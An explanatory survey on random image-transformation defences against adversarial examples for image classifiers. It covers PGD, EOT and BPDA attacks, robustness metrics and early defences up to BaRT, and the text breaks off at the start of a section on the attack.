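# Random image-transformation defences with retrained classifiers, and why adding transformations stops improving robustness

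## Adversarial images, random transformations and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a neural network that gives an image a score for each class on a fixed list, such as cat, dog or teapot. A random transformation defence is meant to protect the classifier from images deliberately altered to fool it. Before an image reaches the network, the defence changes it at random, for instance by blurring it, adding noise, compressing it as a JPEG or swirling it. The defender usually also trains the network on images transformed in the same way (called retraining below), because a network trained only on clean photographs does badly on swirled ones. The best-known defence of this kind is the Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), from 2019, which draws several transformations from a pool of 25.

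An attacker tunes an alteration pixel by pixel to one particular network, so a random change to the image should disrupt that tuning, and more random changes should disrupt it more. Whether they appear to do so in an experiment depends a good deal on how strong the attack was and how the researchers measured robustness.

### Adversarial examples and the standard attack

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly and deliberately so that a classifier gets it wrong. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, write the attacker's task as a maximisation:

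$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \arg\max_{\delta:\ \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\ y)$$

Here x is the image, y is its true label, and L is the loss, which grows as the network assigns less probability to y. The perturbation δ changes each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. The images within this budget form the ε-ball around x. With ε = 8/255, a common choice, a pixel of brightness 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255 can change to any value from 92 to 108.

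A robustness figure makes sense only with the attack budget, ε, at which it was measured. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, trained a small network to withstand attacks at ε = 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. The network classified 72.98% of test images correctly under attack at that budget, but only 8.35% at ε = 0.2.

Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a real network, so attackers climb towards it. The usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of robustness testing. One step is

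$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^{i} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f(x^{i}),\ y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient ∇L shows which direction to change each pixel to raise the loss of the network f. The attacker uses only the gradient's sign, moves every pixel by the step size α in that direction, and then applies the projection Π, which returns any pixel outside the ε-ball to its edge. For example, if a pixel starts at 100, with ε = 8 and α = 2, four upward steps bring it to 108. A fifth would bring it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

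PGD might stop at a local maximum where the loss is well below the highest attainable. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the worst that any gradient-based attack can do. But the networks they tested always give the same answer to the same image, which a random transformation defence does not. The same group also used PGD for adversarial training, a defence in which the network learns from adversarial examples generated during training.

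A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and wants. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network and the defence completely. In a black-box attack, the attacker has only queries to the model, its training data, or both. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) refine the white-box case for randomised defences by assuming that the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the particular draw that will be applied to the image. An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a class chosen in advance. Targeted attacks can be the more informative test on ImageNet, because an untargeted attack succeeds there even if the model only mistakes a German shepherd for a Doberman.

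### The defended classifier

The transformed image is t(x; θ), where θ represents the defence's random choices of which transformations to use, their order and their strength. The defended classifier is f(t(x; θ)), and its output for the same image may differ each time it runs.

The pool size K is the number of kinds of transformation the defence can draw from, and the sequence length k is the number it applies to one image. With K = 25 and k = 5 there are 25 × 24 × 23 × 22 × 21 = 6,375,600 ordered sequences, not counting the choice of strength for each step. With k = 10 there are about 12 trillion. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives this growth as the reason an attacker should find BaRT hard to prepare for.

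"More transformations" can therefore mean a larger K or a larger k. Raising K with k fixed adds variety and need not distort any single image more, while raising k applies more changes to every image, including the clean ones. In Sitawarin and colleagues' version, each chosen transformation also has a probability of being skipped, so k is the maximum number applied to an image.

Since single answers vary, the defender usually runs the same image through the defence several times and combines the outputs. There are three usual rules:

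- Majority vote: each run names a class, and the most frequent class wins.
- Average probabilities: the defender averages the class probabilities (the output of the softmax function, which turns raw scores into numbers that sum to one) and takes the largest.
- Average logits: the defender averages the raw scores, or logits, and takes the largest.

These rules can give different results. Suppose there are two classes, and in three runs the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 2, 2 and −6. The majority vote favours cat, two to one. The cat probabilities are 0.88, 0.88 and 0.002, so their average of 0.59 also favours cat. But the logit margins average to −0.67, which favours dog, because one extreme run outweighs two moderate ones. With margins of 0.4, 0.4 and −3, the vote still favours cat, but the average cat probability is only 0.41, which favours dog.

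Sitawarin and colleagues compared the three rules on their best defence. They chose to average probabilities, normally over 20 runs, because majority vote had poor accuracy on clean images and averaging logits gave poor robustness. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, by Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, used a majority vote over 500 runs.

The number of runs also affects the results. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, measured this on purification defences, which use a generative model to clean an image through many small random steps. With one run per image, one such defence classified 85.69% of unattacked images and 40.20% of attacked ones correctly. With 50 runs, the figures were 92.94% and 35.29%. Averaging over runs plausibly removes chance errors on unattacked images and chance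 correct answers on attacked ones. With infinitely many runs, the defence would become a deterministic classifier. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should target that classifier and use enough runs to approximate it before counting an attack as successful.

### Getting a gradient through the defence

PGD needs the gradient of the loss with respect to the original image, so it must backpropagate through t as well as f. Transformations obstruct this in two ways, which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call shattered gradients and stochastic gradients.

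Shattered gradients arise when a transformation has no useful derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers. Rounding turns both 2.4 and 2.41 into 2, so the slope is zero and PGD has no useful gradient to follow, though the network behind the rounding may be as fragile as before. An attacker can get around this with the backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the image forward through the true transformation but uses a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass. The simplest stand-in is the identity function, with slope 1, which is reasonable when the output looks much like the input, as it does with JPEG. For other transformations, the attacker can train a small neural network to imitate them.

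BPDA gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. With a bad stand-in, the attack can fail completely, which makes the defence look stronger than it is. Sitawarin and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their work by using smooth transformations in the defence itself. Their replacement for rounding takes the rounded value and adds the cube of the difference between the original and rounded values. For example, 2.4 becomes 2.064, and the slope there is 0.48, which PGD can use.

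Stochastic gradients are the other obstacle. The gradient depends on θ, and the θ that the attacker draws will not be the one the defence draws later. Here the remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which raises the average loss over the defence's randomness. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so the attacker can estimate it from m random draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[L(f(t(x;\theta)),y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \nabla_x L\big(f(t(x;\theta_j)),\ y\big)$$

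A one-pixel image shows how this works. The pixel is x = 0.5, and the loss is (u − 0.5)², where u is the value that reaches the network. The defence adds either −0.1 or +0.2 to the pixel with equal probability. The attacker draws three shifts and gets −0.1, +0.2 and +0.2.

| Draw | Value reaching the network | Slope of the loss, 2(u − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| +0.2 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
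| +0.2 | 0.7 | +0.4 |
| Average | | +0.2 |

The average is positive, so the attacker brightens the pixel. A step of 0.05 raises the mean loss over these draws from 0.03 to 0.0425. Using only the first draw, the attacker would have darkened the pixel and lowered the mean loss to 0.0225. The true average slope is +0.1, so a single draw has the wrong sign half the time. The average of three draws has the wrong sign only when all three are −0.1, which happens one time in eight. Three times in eight, the draws cancel exactly and the pixel stays where it is.

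EOT was first used to make adversarial objects that still fool a classifier when the camera angle changes. In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used it to design a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. They also observed that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. If the perturbation size is limited, it is therefore reasonable to expect a defence with more transformations to protect better.

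EOT with m draws per step needs m times as many gradient computations, and it is not always needed. Gao and colleagues attacked a defence that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. Ten PGD steps with five draws each fooled the defence on every image, and so did fifty steps with one draw each. Each step uses a new random draw, so a long attack does some of the averaging even without EOT. EOT began to help once the randomness was large enough.

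The number of draws needed depends less on how many sequences are possible than on how closely their gradients agree. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) measures agreement by the squared cosine of the angle between the gradients through two transformations. This is 0 when the gradients are at right angles and 1 when they point in the same or exactly opposite directions, although opposite gradients would cancel in an EOT average. If the gradients through most of 12 trillion sequences point in a similar direction, a few dozen draws will find it. PGD with EOT is still used to test randomised defences, for instance in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), which warns that attacks that mishandle the randomness overestimate robustness.

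### What the percentages count

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the defended classifier gets right. Adversarial accuracy is the share of all test images that it still gets right under a specified attack. Attack success rate is the share of eligible images on which the attack reaches its goal. For an untargeted attack, the eligible images are usually those the classifier got right before the attack.

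The last two have different denominators, so they can rank the same two defences in opposite orders. The example below uses two invented defences, each tested on 1,000 images, and an attack that never turns a wrong answer into a right one.

| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 600 | 900 |
| Still right under attack | 300 | 360 |
| Clean accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Adversarial accuracy | 30% | 36% |
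| Attack success rate | 50% | 60% |

B is the better defence by adversarial accuracy, but A is better by attack success rate, because that rate excludes the 400 images that A misclassified without an attack. A's result can be described as either "30% robust" or "half of all attacks fail". The gap between the two measures is wider for targeted attacks, which succeed only when an image is given the attacker's chosen label. If that label is "teapot" and 96 of 960 eligible images receive it, the success rate is 10%, even if another 200 are given other wrong labels.

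The images included in robustness measurements vary between papers. Durgule uses all test images as the denominator. Gao and colleagues exclude images misclassified before the attack from their attack success rates, and the "robust accuracy" in their theory also counts only images classified correctly before the attack.

Evaluating a random defence also requires deciding whether a single wrong answer counts as a failure. Sitawarin and colleagues ran AutoAttack, a standard bundle of four attacks, against their defence. Accuracy was 85.46% when averaged over ten fresh classifications of each attacked image, and 77.34% when they counted an image as a failure if the defence had misclassified it even once during the attack. Their error margins, often under half a percentage point, cover the defence's random draws but not the choice of 1,000 test images, which adds an uncertainty of about three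 points either way when accuracy is near 50%.

### The datasets

Four collections of labelled images recur in the experiments.

| Dataset | Usual input size in pixels | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28, grey | 10 (clothing) |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32, colour | 10 |
| Imagenette | 224 × 224, colour | 10 (taken from ImageNet) |
| ImageNet | 224 × 224, colour | 1,000 |

Random guessing scores 10% on the first three datasets and 0.1% on ImageNet, so the same accuracy on two datasets can reflect different levels of difficulty. Perturbation budgets also differ. Sitawarin and colleagues allow 16/255 on Imagenette and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They used Imagenette because BaRT's designers had worked on ImageNet, but adversarial training on the full dataset would have taken too much computation.

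Image size also changes what a transformation does. A blur five pixels wide spans about 2% of the width of a 224-pixel ImageNet picture and 16% of a 32-pixel CIFAR-10 picture, where it can wipe out an animal's face. JPEG works in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so the ImageNet picture has 784 blocks and the CIFAR-10 picture has 16. Sitawarin and colleagues note that some transformations work poorly at low resolution, so a sequence of ten that leaves an ImageNet photograph recognisable may leave very little of a CIFAR-10 picture.

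## Defences with one or a few transformations, 2017 to 2018

### Retraining on compressed images

Retraining a classifier on transformed images goes back at least to *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017), which used a single transformation, JPEG compression. JPEG removes fine detail that people hardly notice, and adversarial perturbations are often detail of that kind. Das and colleagues attacked small networks trained on CIFAR-10 and on German traffic signs, compressed the attacked images, and counted how many the networks still misclassified. Light compression undid many of the attacks. Heavier compression undid more, up to a point, but beyond that errors rose again, probably because the compression was damaging the images.

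To remedy this damage, they retrained the network at nine JPEG qualities, from 100 down to 20, starting each time from the previous network's weights. They called this "vaccinating" the network. Of the nine networks, the one retrained at quality 20 did best on images of quality 20 and worst on images of quality 100, so retraining fitted each network to roughly one degree of compression. The attacker in these tests targeted the original network and did not know about the compression.

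### Five transformations on ImageNet

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, took the idea to ImageNet. Their network was ResNet-50, which classifies 76% of clean images correctly, and they tried five transformations:

- Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels, enlarges each to full size and averages the predictions.
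- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour channel to 3 bits, or eight levels.
- JPEG compression runs at quality 75.
- Total variance minimisation (TVM) drops about half the pixels at random and rebuilds the image from the rest.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 × 5 pixels. For each patch it looks up the most similar ones among a million patches from clean photographs and uses one of those.

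TVM needs a little more explanation. If m marks the pixels that the defence keeps, the rebuilt image z solves

$$\min_{z}\ \|m \odot (z - x)\|_2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(z)$$

The first term keeps z close to the image x at the surviving pixels. TV(z) adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so minimising the second term smooths the image, which tends to remove a faint speckled perturbation.

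The attacks were FGSM (a single step along the sign of the gradient), iterated FGSM, DeepFool (which looks for the smallest change that crosses a class boundary) and Carlini–Wagner (which looks for a change that causes a wrong answer while penalising large changes). Guo and colleagues measured attack strength by normalised L2 dissimilarity, the L2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image.

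The first experiments assumed a grey-box attacker, who has the network's weights but does not know that the input is transformed first. With no defence, the attacks fooled the network almost every time. With a transformation at test time and no retraining, cropping restored accuracy to 40–60%, and TVM and quilting to 30–40%. Cropping had an advantage because the network's ordinary training had included random crops but no quilted images. Quilting also severely reduced accuracy on clean images.

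Next they trained new networks on transformed images and tested them on the same adversarial images. Accuracy was much higher for all the transformations. Quilting now stopped 80–90% of the attacks, which corresponds to an adversarial accuracy of about 65%, since the undefended network classifies only 76% of unattacked images correctly.

But retraining had two effects. The new network coped better with quilted images, and it was no longer the network the attacker had targeted, which is why Guo and colleagues call this test black-box. To separate the two effects, they ran the attacks again on the retrained networks, still without telling the attacker about the transformation. All figures below are for ResNet-50 at a dissimilarity of 0.06.

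| Attack | Quilting, attacker has the original network | Quilting, attacker has the retrained network | TVM, attacker has the retrained network | Cropping, attacker has the retrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 69.7% | 66.3% | 65.4% |
| FGSM | 65.5% | 39.6% | 31.4% | 49.5% |
| Iterated FGSM | 65.6% | 33.2% | 41.0% | 43.9% |
| DeepFool | 65.2% | 34.5% | 44.7% | 44.9% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 64.1% | 30.5% | 48.4% | 41.1% |

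When the attacker had the right network, quilting fell back to 31–40%, about the same as without retraining. The comparison is rough because the earlier range covers several attack strengths, and the earlier version of quilting always used the nearest patch instead of choosing randomly from the nearest ten. Still, it suggests that retraining on quilted images mainly restored clean accuracy, and that most of the apparent gain in robustness came from the attacker having the wrong network. TVM kept more of its gain, at least against DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner.

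Guo and colleagues also combined cropping, TVM and quilting, mostly by averaging predictions, with half the weight on quilting and the other half spread over ten TVM reconstructions. In the black-box test on ResNet-50, this was 1.2 to 1.9 points more accurate than quilting alone. Clean accuracy also rose by 2.1 points, so the gain may come only from averaging several predictions. The gain was larger against grey-box DeepFool, where the combination reached 51.5% and the best single transformation reached 44.9%.

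### Random resizing and padding

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) presents a defence designed to need no retraining. It enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size between 299 and 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame of zeros, which gives 12,528 possible patterns. These changes are small enough that networks trained in the ordinary way still classify images accurately. On 5,000 images that all four test networks classified correctly, accuracy with the defence was between 97.3% and 99.3%.

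They tested three attackers. One did not know about the defence, one attacked a single fixed pattern of resizing and padding, and one attacked 21 fixed patterns together. These are the accuracies for Inception-v3, the weakest of the four networks on clean images. The last column comes from a subset of 500 images.

| Attack | Defence unknown | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
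| FGSM, ε = 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The figures near 97% are weaker evidence of robustness than they look. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner both aim for very small perturbations, so their images end up just across a class boundary, and almost any disturbance can push them back. Xie and colleagues restored accuracy to 97.8% against Carlini–Wagner just by enlarging the image by one pixel, from 330 to 331. The last column shows a more serious weakness. A Carlini–Wagner attack on just 21 of the 12,528 patterns lowered the defence's accuracy by 34 points. Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack on all the patterns as "computationally impossible".

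They also ran a small early test of whether adding transformations helps. They added random brightness, saturation, hue or contrast, one at a time, to resizing and padding. Against the weakest FGSM attack, accuracy on Inception-v3 rose from 65.1% to between 66.5% and 69.0%. Against Carlini–Wagner, accuracy changed by at most 0.4 points, though there was almost no room left for improvement. They tested these additions only against an attacker who did not know about the defence.

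*Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that resizing and padding, combined with an adversarially trained network, took second place in the defence track at the machine-learning conference NIPS in 2017. Xie and colleagues give a score of 0.924 for the combination and 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone, which came 56th of 107. However, every defence in the competition received the same attacked images, so the score is weak evidence of how well this defence would resist an attacker who had studied it.

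### The attacks of 2018

Athalye and colleagues implemented that attacker. They ran targeted attacks on a standard Inception-v3, using 1,000 random ImageNet images, each with a random target class.

The attack on Guo and colleagues' defences varied with the transformation. It used EOT alone for cropping, which is random but differentiable, and BPDA with the identity function for bit-depth reduction and JPEG. TVM and quilting are both random and non-differentiable, so they required EOT and BPDA together. The classifier assigned every attacked image to the attacker's chosen class, and accuracy fell to 0% for the strongest defence.

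The size of the perturbation in this result is unclear. Athalye and colleagues say they used the smallest budget that Guo and colleagues had considered, and describe it as a root-mean-square change of 0.05 per pixel and a normalised dissimilarity of 0.01. These figures cannot both be right, because pixel values are at most 1, so a root-mean-square change of 0.05 gives a normalised dissimilarity of at least 0.05. Their summary table lists a root-mean-square change of 0.005, which would be consistent with a dissimilarity of 0.01. If 0.05 is correct, the attack was stronger than they describe.

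They also seem to have broken the transformations without the retraining that Guo and colleagues recommended, since they describe the network as a standard one and mention no training on quilted or TVM images. Retraining probably would not have saved the defence, given how far accuracy with quilting fell in the table above even when the attacker did not know about it. JPEG compression has done no better since then. In 2025, Guesmi and Shafique found that it left four networks with accuracy close to zero under adaptive PGD and AutoAttack.

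The attack on resizing and padding was simpler. Athalye and colleagues thought that the earlier attack had overfitted to its 21 patterns, finding perturbations that worked on those but not on the rest. Their attack used EOT, with new patterns at every step. They counted an image as a success only if the defended network misclassified it ten times out of ten. The attack still reached its target class every time at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0.0%. The 32.8% is the FGSM figure from the table above, which was measured with a slightly larger budget, so the improvement came from the method and not from a bigger perturbation.

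### The same attacks without averaging

In 2018, it was natural to conclude that the attacks had succeeded because of EOT. Gao and colleagues tested this in 2022 by running the published attack code with EOT switched off.

| Defence | Setting | Steps | Draws per step | Step size | Gradient computations | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping (Guo and colleagues) | With EOT | 1,000 | 30 | 0.1 | 30,000 | 100% |
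| | Without EOT | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Resizing and padding (Xie and colleagues) | With EOT | 1,000 | 30 | 0.1 | 30,000 | 100% |
| | Without EOT | 200 | 1 | 0.1 | 200 | 100% |

Neither attack needed extra steps to make up for the missing draws. One broke cropping with the same number of steps and a step size a hundred times smaller, and the other broke resizing and padding with a fifth of the steps and nothing else changed. According to the paper's appendix, the Guo row covers only cropping, so it is not evidence about TVM or quilting, where the attacker also has to get past a missing gradient. The ablation was also untargeted, which is easier than what Athalye and colleagues had done. Gao and colleagues got similar results on three other defences that researchers had previously broken with EOT, with success rates from 96.1% to 100%, but they had to run many more steps for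 two of them.

Resizing and padding shows why this points to too little randomness. An attack of 200 steps with one draw each can sample at most 200 of the 12,528 patterns, or 1.6%, yet the perturbation it produced also worked on patterns it had not sampled. That can happen only if the patterns give the network similar inputs, and they do, because the network always receives the same picture, enlarged by up to about 10% and shifted by at most 32 pixels. The averaging that a long attack does anyway was therefore enough, as it was with the random rotations. A small step size helps this averaging because no single draw can then change the image much.

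Gao and colleagues concluded that more randomness was a promising way to strengthen such defences, but they also found that a defence protects less as retraining makes the network more invariant to it.

### Combining weak defences

Using more transformations at once is an obvious way to add randomness. There was already some evidence against combining defences in general. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested whether three combinations of weak defences were strong against an attacker who knew everything about them. Most of these defences try to detect and reject adversarial images instead of classifying them correctly, so the attacker had to cause a wrong answer and also avoid detection. For each combination, He and colleagues measured the L2 length of the perturbation the attacker needed, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

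Feature squeezing was the combination closest to the defences above. It classifies the original image, a copy with fewer colour levels and a copy smoothed by a median filter, and rejects the image if the three sets of class probabilities differ too much. Its designers paired the two transformations because reducing colours removes small changes to many pixels, while smoothing removes large changes to a few. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, attacks needed an average perturbation of 1.38 with no defence, 3.86 with colour reduction alone and 4.76 with the combination, while smoothing alone gave no improvement. On CIFAR-10, attacks needed 0.60 against the combination, less than the 0.95 against colour reduction alone. Since an image that gets past the combination must normally fool the colour-reduced copy too, the search against colour reduction alone had probably missed some smaller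 perturbations.

The second combination was a set of MNIST classifiers, one general and the others each trained on a subset of the digits. Its design assumed that an attacker could not fool all of them at once. He et al. did so with perturbations 81% larger than those needed to fool a single classifier.

For the third they joined three detectors that different groups had designed separately, and rejected an image if any one of the three flagged it. On CIFAR-10 this raised the perturbation needed from 0.11 to 0.18, still too small to see. They then looked at whether adversarial images made to evade one detector would also evade another:

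| Made to evade | Evades Gong | Evades Metzen | Evades Feinman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gong | 100% | 43% | 96% |
| Metzen | 51% | 100% | 92% |
| Feinman | 21% | 18% | 100% |

Each detector is named after its first author. The Feinman detector added almost nothing to either of the others, because nearly all the adversarial examples that evaded them also evaded it. He et al. attributed the combination's weakness to this kind of transfer.

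In all three cases, either the attack succeeded on every image or He and colleagues report no image that resisted it. They seem right to say in their title that ensembles of weak defences "are not strong". Combining defences did have some effect, since the attacker usually had to make a somewhat larger change, which could save some images under a fixed perturbation budget. Athalye and colleagues cited this work when they broke Guo and colleagues' transformations one by one, remarking that a combination is usually not much stronger than its strongest part.

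Other researchers continued to recommend combining defences. *Shield* (2018), another JPEG defence, presented compression as one layer to use alongside others, citing the long record of layered protection in computer security. *ATHENA* (2020) reported that two or three transformations are rarely effective against every kind of attacker, but that a larger and more varied set of weak defences can compensate for one another's weaknesses.

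The evidence from 2017 and 2018 did not rule out that a defence combining many random transformations could work. On small images, He and colleagues had combined only two or three kinds of defence, none of them random. Guo and colleagues had combined three transformations, and Xie and colleagues had started with a pair and tested adding others one at a time. Those defences may have failed because the gradients through their random draws were too similar. If so, a defence that might blur, swirl, recolour or compress the image, in any order, could make the gradients differ so much that averaging them would no longer help the attacker. In *Barrage of Random Transforms for Adversarially Robust Defense*, Raff, Sylvester and colleagues (2019) made this case for BaRT, arguing that twenty-five transformations might hold where two or three had failed.

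## The Barrage of Random Transforms on ImageNet, 2019

Raff and colleagues accepted that single transformations can be defeated, as the attacks of 2018 had shown. They attacked each of their 25 transformations separately and defeated every one with 100% reliability, according to NVIDIA's *Combating Adversarial Attacks with a Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT)*, an article from the same team. Any protection BaRT gives must therefore come from combining the transformations.

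The BaRT team did not release its code or trained network, so some details of the design come from researchers who rebuilt it. Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020), in *Beware the Black-Box*, asked the team for advice and followed it as closely as they could. The team also helped Sitawarin and colleagues.

### The ten groups

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* lists ten groups containing 25 transformations in all, but does not give the size of each group. The table below reconstructs the groups from two later catalogues, one by Sitawarin and colleagues and the other by Liu, DiValentin and colleagues in *Build a Computationally Efficient Strong Defense Against Adversarial Example Attacks*.

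| Group | Members | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Colour precision | Fewer levels in each colour channel | 1 |
| JPEG | Compression at a random quality | 1 |
| Swirl | Twisting the pixels around a point | 1 |
| Noise | Gaussian, Poisson, speckle, salt, pepper, or salt and pepper | 1 |
| Fourier | Removing random frequencies | 1 |
| Zoom | Enlarging a random crop; seam carving | 2 |
| Contrast | Histogram equalisation; adaptive equalisation; contrast stretching | 3 |
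| Colour space | Random shifts in HSV, XYZ, LAB or YUV | 4 |
| Greyscale | Four ways of mixing the colour channels | 4 |
| Denoising | Gaussian blur; median, mean and bilateral filters; Chambolle, wavelet and non-local means denoising | 7 |

The numbers add up to 25 if noise counts as one transformation with six settings, and to 30 if each kind of noise counts separately. Sitawarin and colleagues give 30 for BaRT, so the reconstruction is probably right.

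HSV, XYZ, LAB and YUV are alternatives to red, green and blue for describing a colour. HSV, for example, uses hue, saturation and brightness. The Fourier transformation writes the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves, drops some of them at random, and adds up the rest. Seam carving shrinks an image by deleting winding lines of pixels that contain little detail.

Several transformations in the pool had already failed as defences on their own. Guo and colleagues tried five transformations in 2017, including JPEG compression and reduced colour precision. The pool also included Chambolle's algorithm, which minimises total variation as their TVM defence did, but without first dropping pixels.

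### One photograph through five transformations

For each image, BaRT draws k transformations, puts them in a random order and draws random settings for each. The defended classifier's answer is

$$\hat{y} = f\Big(t_{\pi(1)}\big(t_{\pi(2)}(\dots t_{\pi(k)}(x)\dots)\big)\Big)$$

where f is the network and π is the random order. The innermost transformation acts first. The image x may already contain an attacker's perturbation, because the defence makes its draws only when the image arrives.

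Suppose x is a photograph of a cat, attacked with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and k is 5. The draw below is invented, but all its transformations come from BaRT's pool.

| Step | Transformation | Random settings | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swirl | 60-pixel radius around the left ear | The ear and the wall behind it twist |
| 2 | Contrast stretching | Brightness 50 becomes 0, and 200 becomes 255 | Dark fur turns black and pale fur turns white |
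| 3 | Colour precision | 16 levels per channel | Smooth shading breaks into flat bands |
| 4 | Partial greyscale | 40% grey in each channel | The colours fade |
| 5 | Median filter | 5 × 5 pixels | Whiskers and isolated specks disappear |

The order of the transforms can matter a great deal to a single pixel. Suppose the attacker raised a pixel's red value from 100 to 108, and the swirl leaves that pixel alone. Contrast stretching then subtracts 50 and multiplies by 1.7, which turns 108 into 98.6 and would have turned 100 into 85. With 16 levels, each band is 16 units wide. Rounding to the middle of the band gives 104 for the attacked pixel and 88 for the original, so the attacker's change has grown from 8 units to 16.

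If steps 2 and 3 are swapped, the attacker's change disappears. The values 100 and 108 both lie in the band from 96 to 111, so rounding turns both into 104, and stretching then turns both into 91.8. An attacker who knows that these two transformations will be applied, but not in which order, cannot tell whether a change to this pixel will double or disappear.

If BaRT receives the same photograph again, it might pick noise, JPEG compression, a crop, an HSV shift and a Fourier perturbation instead. NVIDIA's article says that the transformations can alter an image wildly but keep its essence. Liu and colleagues object that an image's meaning degrades sharply once a defence applies more than about four transformations.

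### Retraining and voting

The undefended network was a ResNet-50 that the designers had already trained on ImageNet. According to Mahmood and colleagues, the designers trained it for another 50 epochs (passes through the training images), applying a random number of transformations, from 0 to 5, to each image. If all six numbers were equally likely, one training image in six stayed unchanged and the average image went through 2.5 transformations. At k = 10, the network had to classify images with twice as many transformations as the maximum used in retraining.

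The transforms add a modest amount of work to training. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* compares it to ordinary data augmentation, since the CPU can transform the images while the GPU trains the network. Adversarial training takes much more computation because it has to run an attack on every batch of images.

According to Sitawarin and colleagues, BaRT classifies an image by majority vote over several random runs. Majority voting gave poor clean accuracy when they tried it on their own defence.

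### How many sequences there are

The number of possible sequences depends on whether a sequence can include more than one transformation from the same group. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes drawing transformations freely from the whole pool, so one sequence could include three kinds of denoising.

A stricter rule, allowing at most one transformation from each group, seems likelier given two rebuilt versions and NVIDIA's article. Mahmood and colleagues treat ten as the maximum sequence length on CIFAR-10. On Fashion-MNIST, whose images are grey, they had to leave out the colour space and greyscale groups, and the maximum fell to eight. Under a free draw, the maximum would have been the number of transformations (25 on CIFAR-10), not the number of groups. Liu and colleagues, who say they followed BaRT's method, drew their five transformations from five different groups. NVIDIA's article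 says the team applied up to ten at a time, which also fits the stricter rule.

For each choice of k of the ten groups, the product of the group sizes gives the number of ways to pick one transform from each. Adding these products over every choice of groups and multiplying the total by k! for the order gives the number of sequences under this rule.

| | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Free draw: possible selections | 53,130 | 3,268,760 |
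| Free draw: ordered sequences | 6,375,600 | 11.9 trillion |
| One per group: possible selections | 12,883 | 672 |
| One per group: ordered sequences | 1,545,960 | 2,438,553,600 |

At k = 10 the stricter rule leaves about 2.4 billion sequences, roughly 5,000 times fewer than the free draw. With ten groups and ten steps, every image gets a swirl, JPEG compression, noise, a loss of colour precision and a Fourier perturbation. The selection varies only in which member is taken from each of the five larger groups, which gives 2 × 3 × 4 × 4 × 7 = 672 selections, compared with 12,883 at k = 5. The longer defence therefore varies less in which transformations it applies. It has more sequences only because ten transformations can be ordered in 3.6 million ways and five in only 120.

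It is unclear how much variety the orders add. Swapping two steps can completely change the result for one pixel, as in the example above, but a network responds to thousands of pixels at once. Liu and colleagues found that the order of strong and weak transformations made very little difference to how often their defence detected an attacked image. This evidence is limited because they combined only two or three transformations, and the attacks did not take the transformations into account.

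### Why the number was supposed to matter

If a defence has few possible transformations, an attacker using EOT can sample most of them. BaRT has 1.5 million possible sequences at k = 5, so forty draws cover less than 0.003% of them. According to NVIDIA's article, this makes it much harder to find one perturbation that survives all the possible transformations.

BaRT's large number of possible sequences is at best indirect evidence that gradients from different draws point in different directions. A defence that used only swirls would already have an unlimited number of possible draws, because a swirl's strength is continuous. So did the random rotation defence that Gao and colleagues broke in ten steps, because it could choose any angle within its range. Unlike that defence, BaRT combined different kinds of transformation, which could plausibly make the gradients point in different directions.

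### The attack

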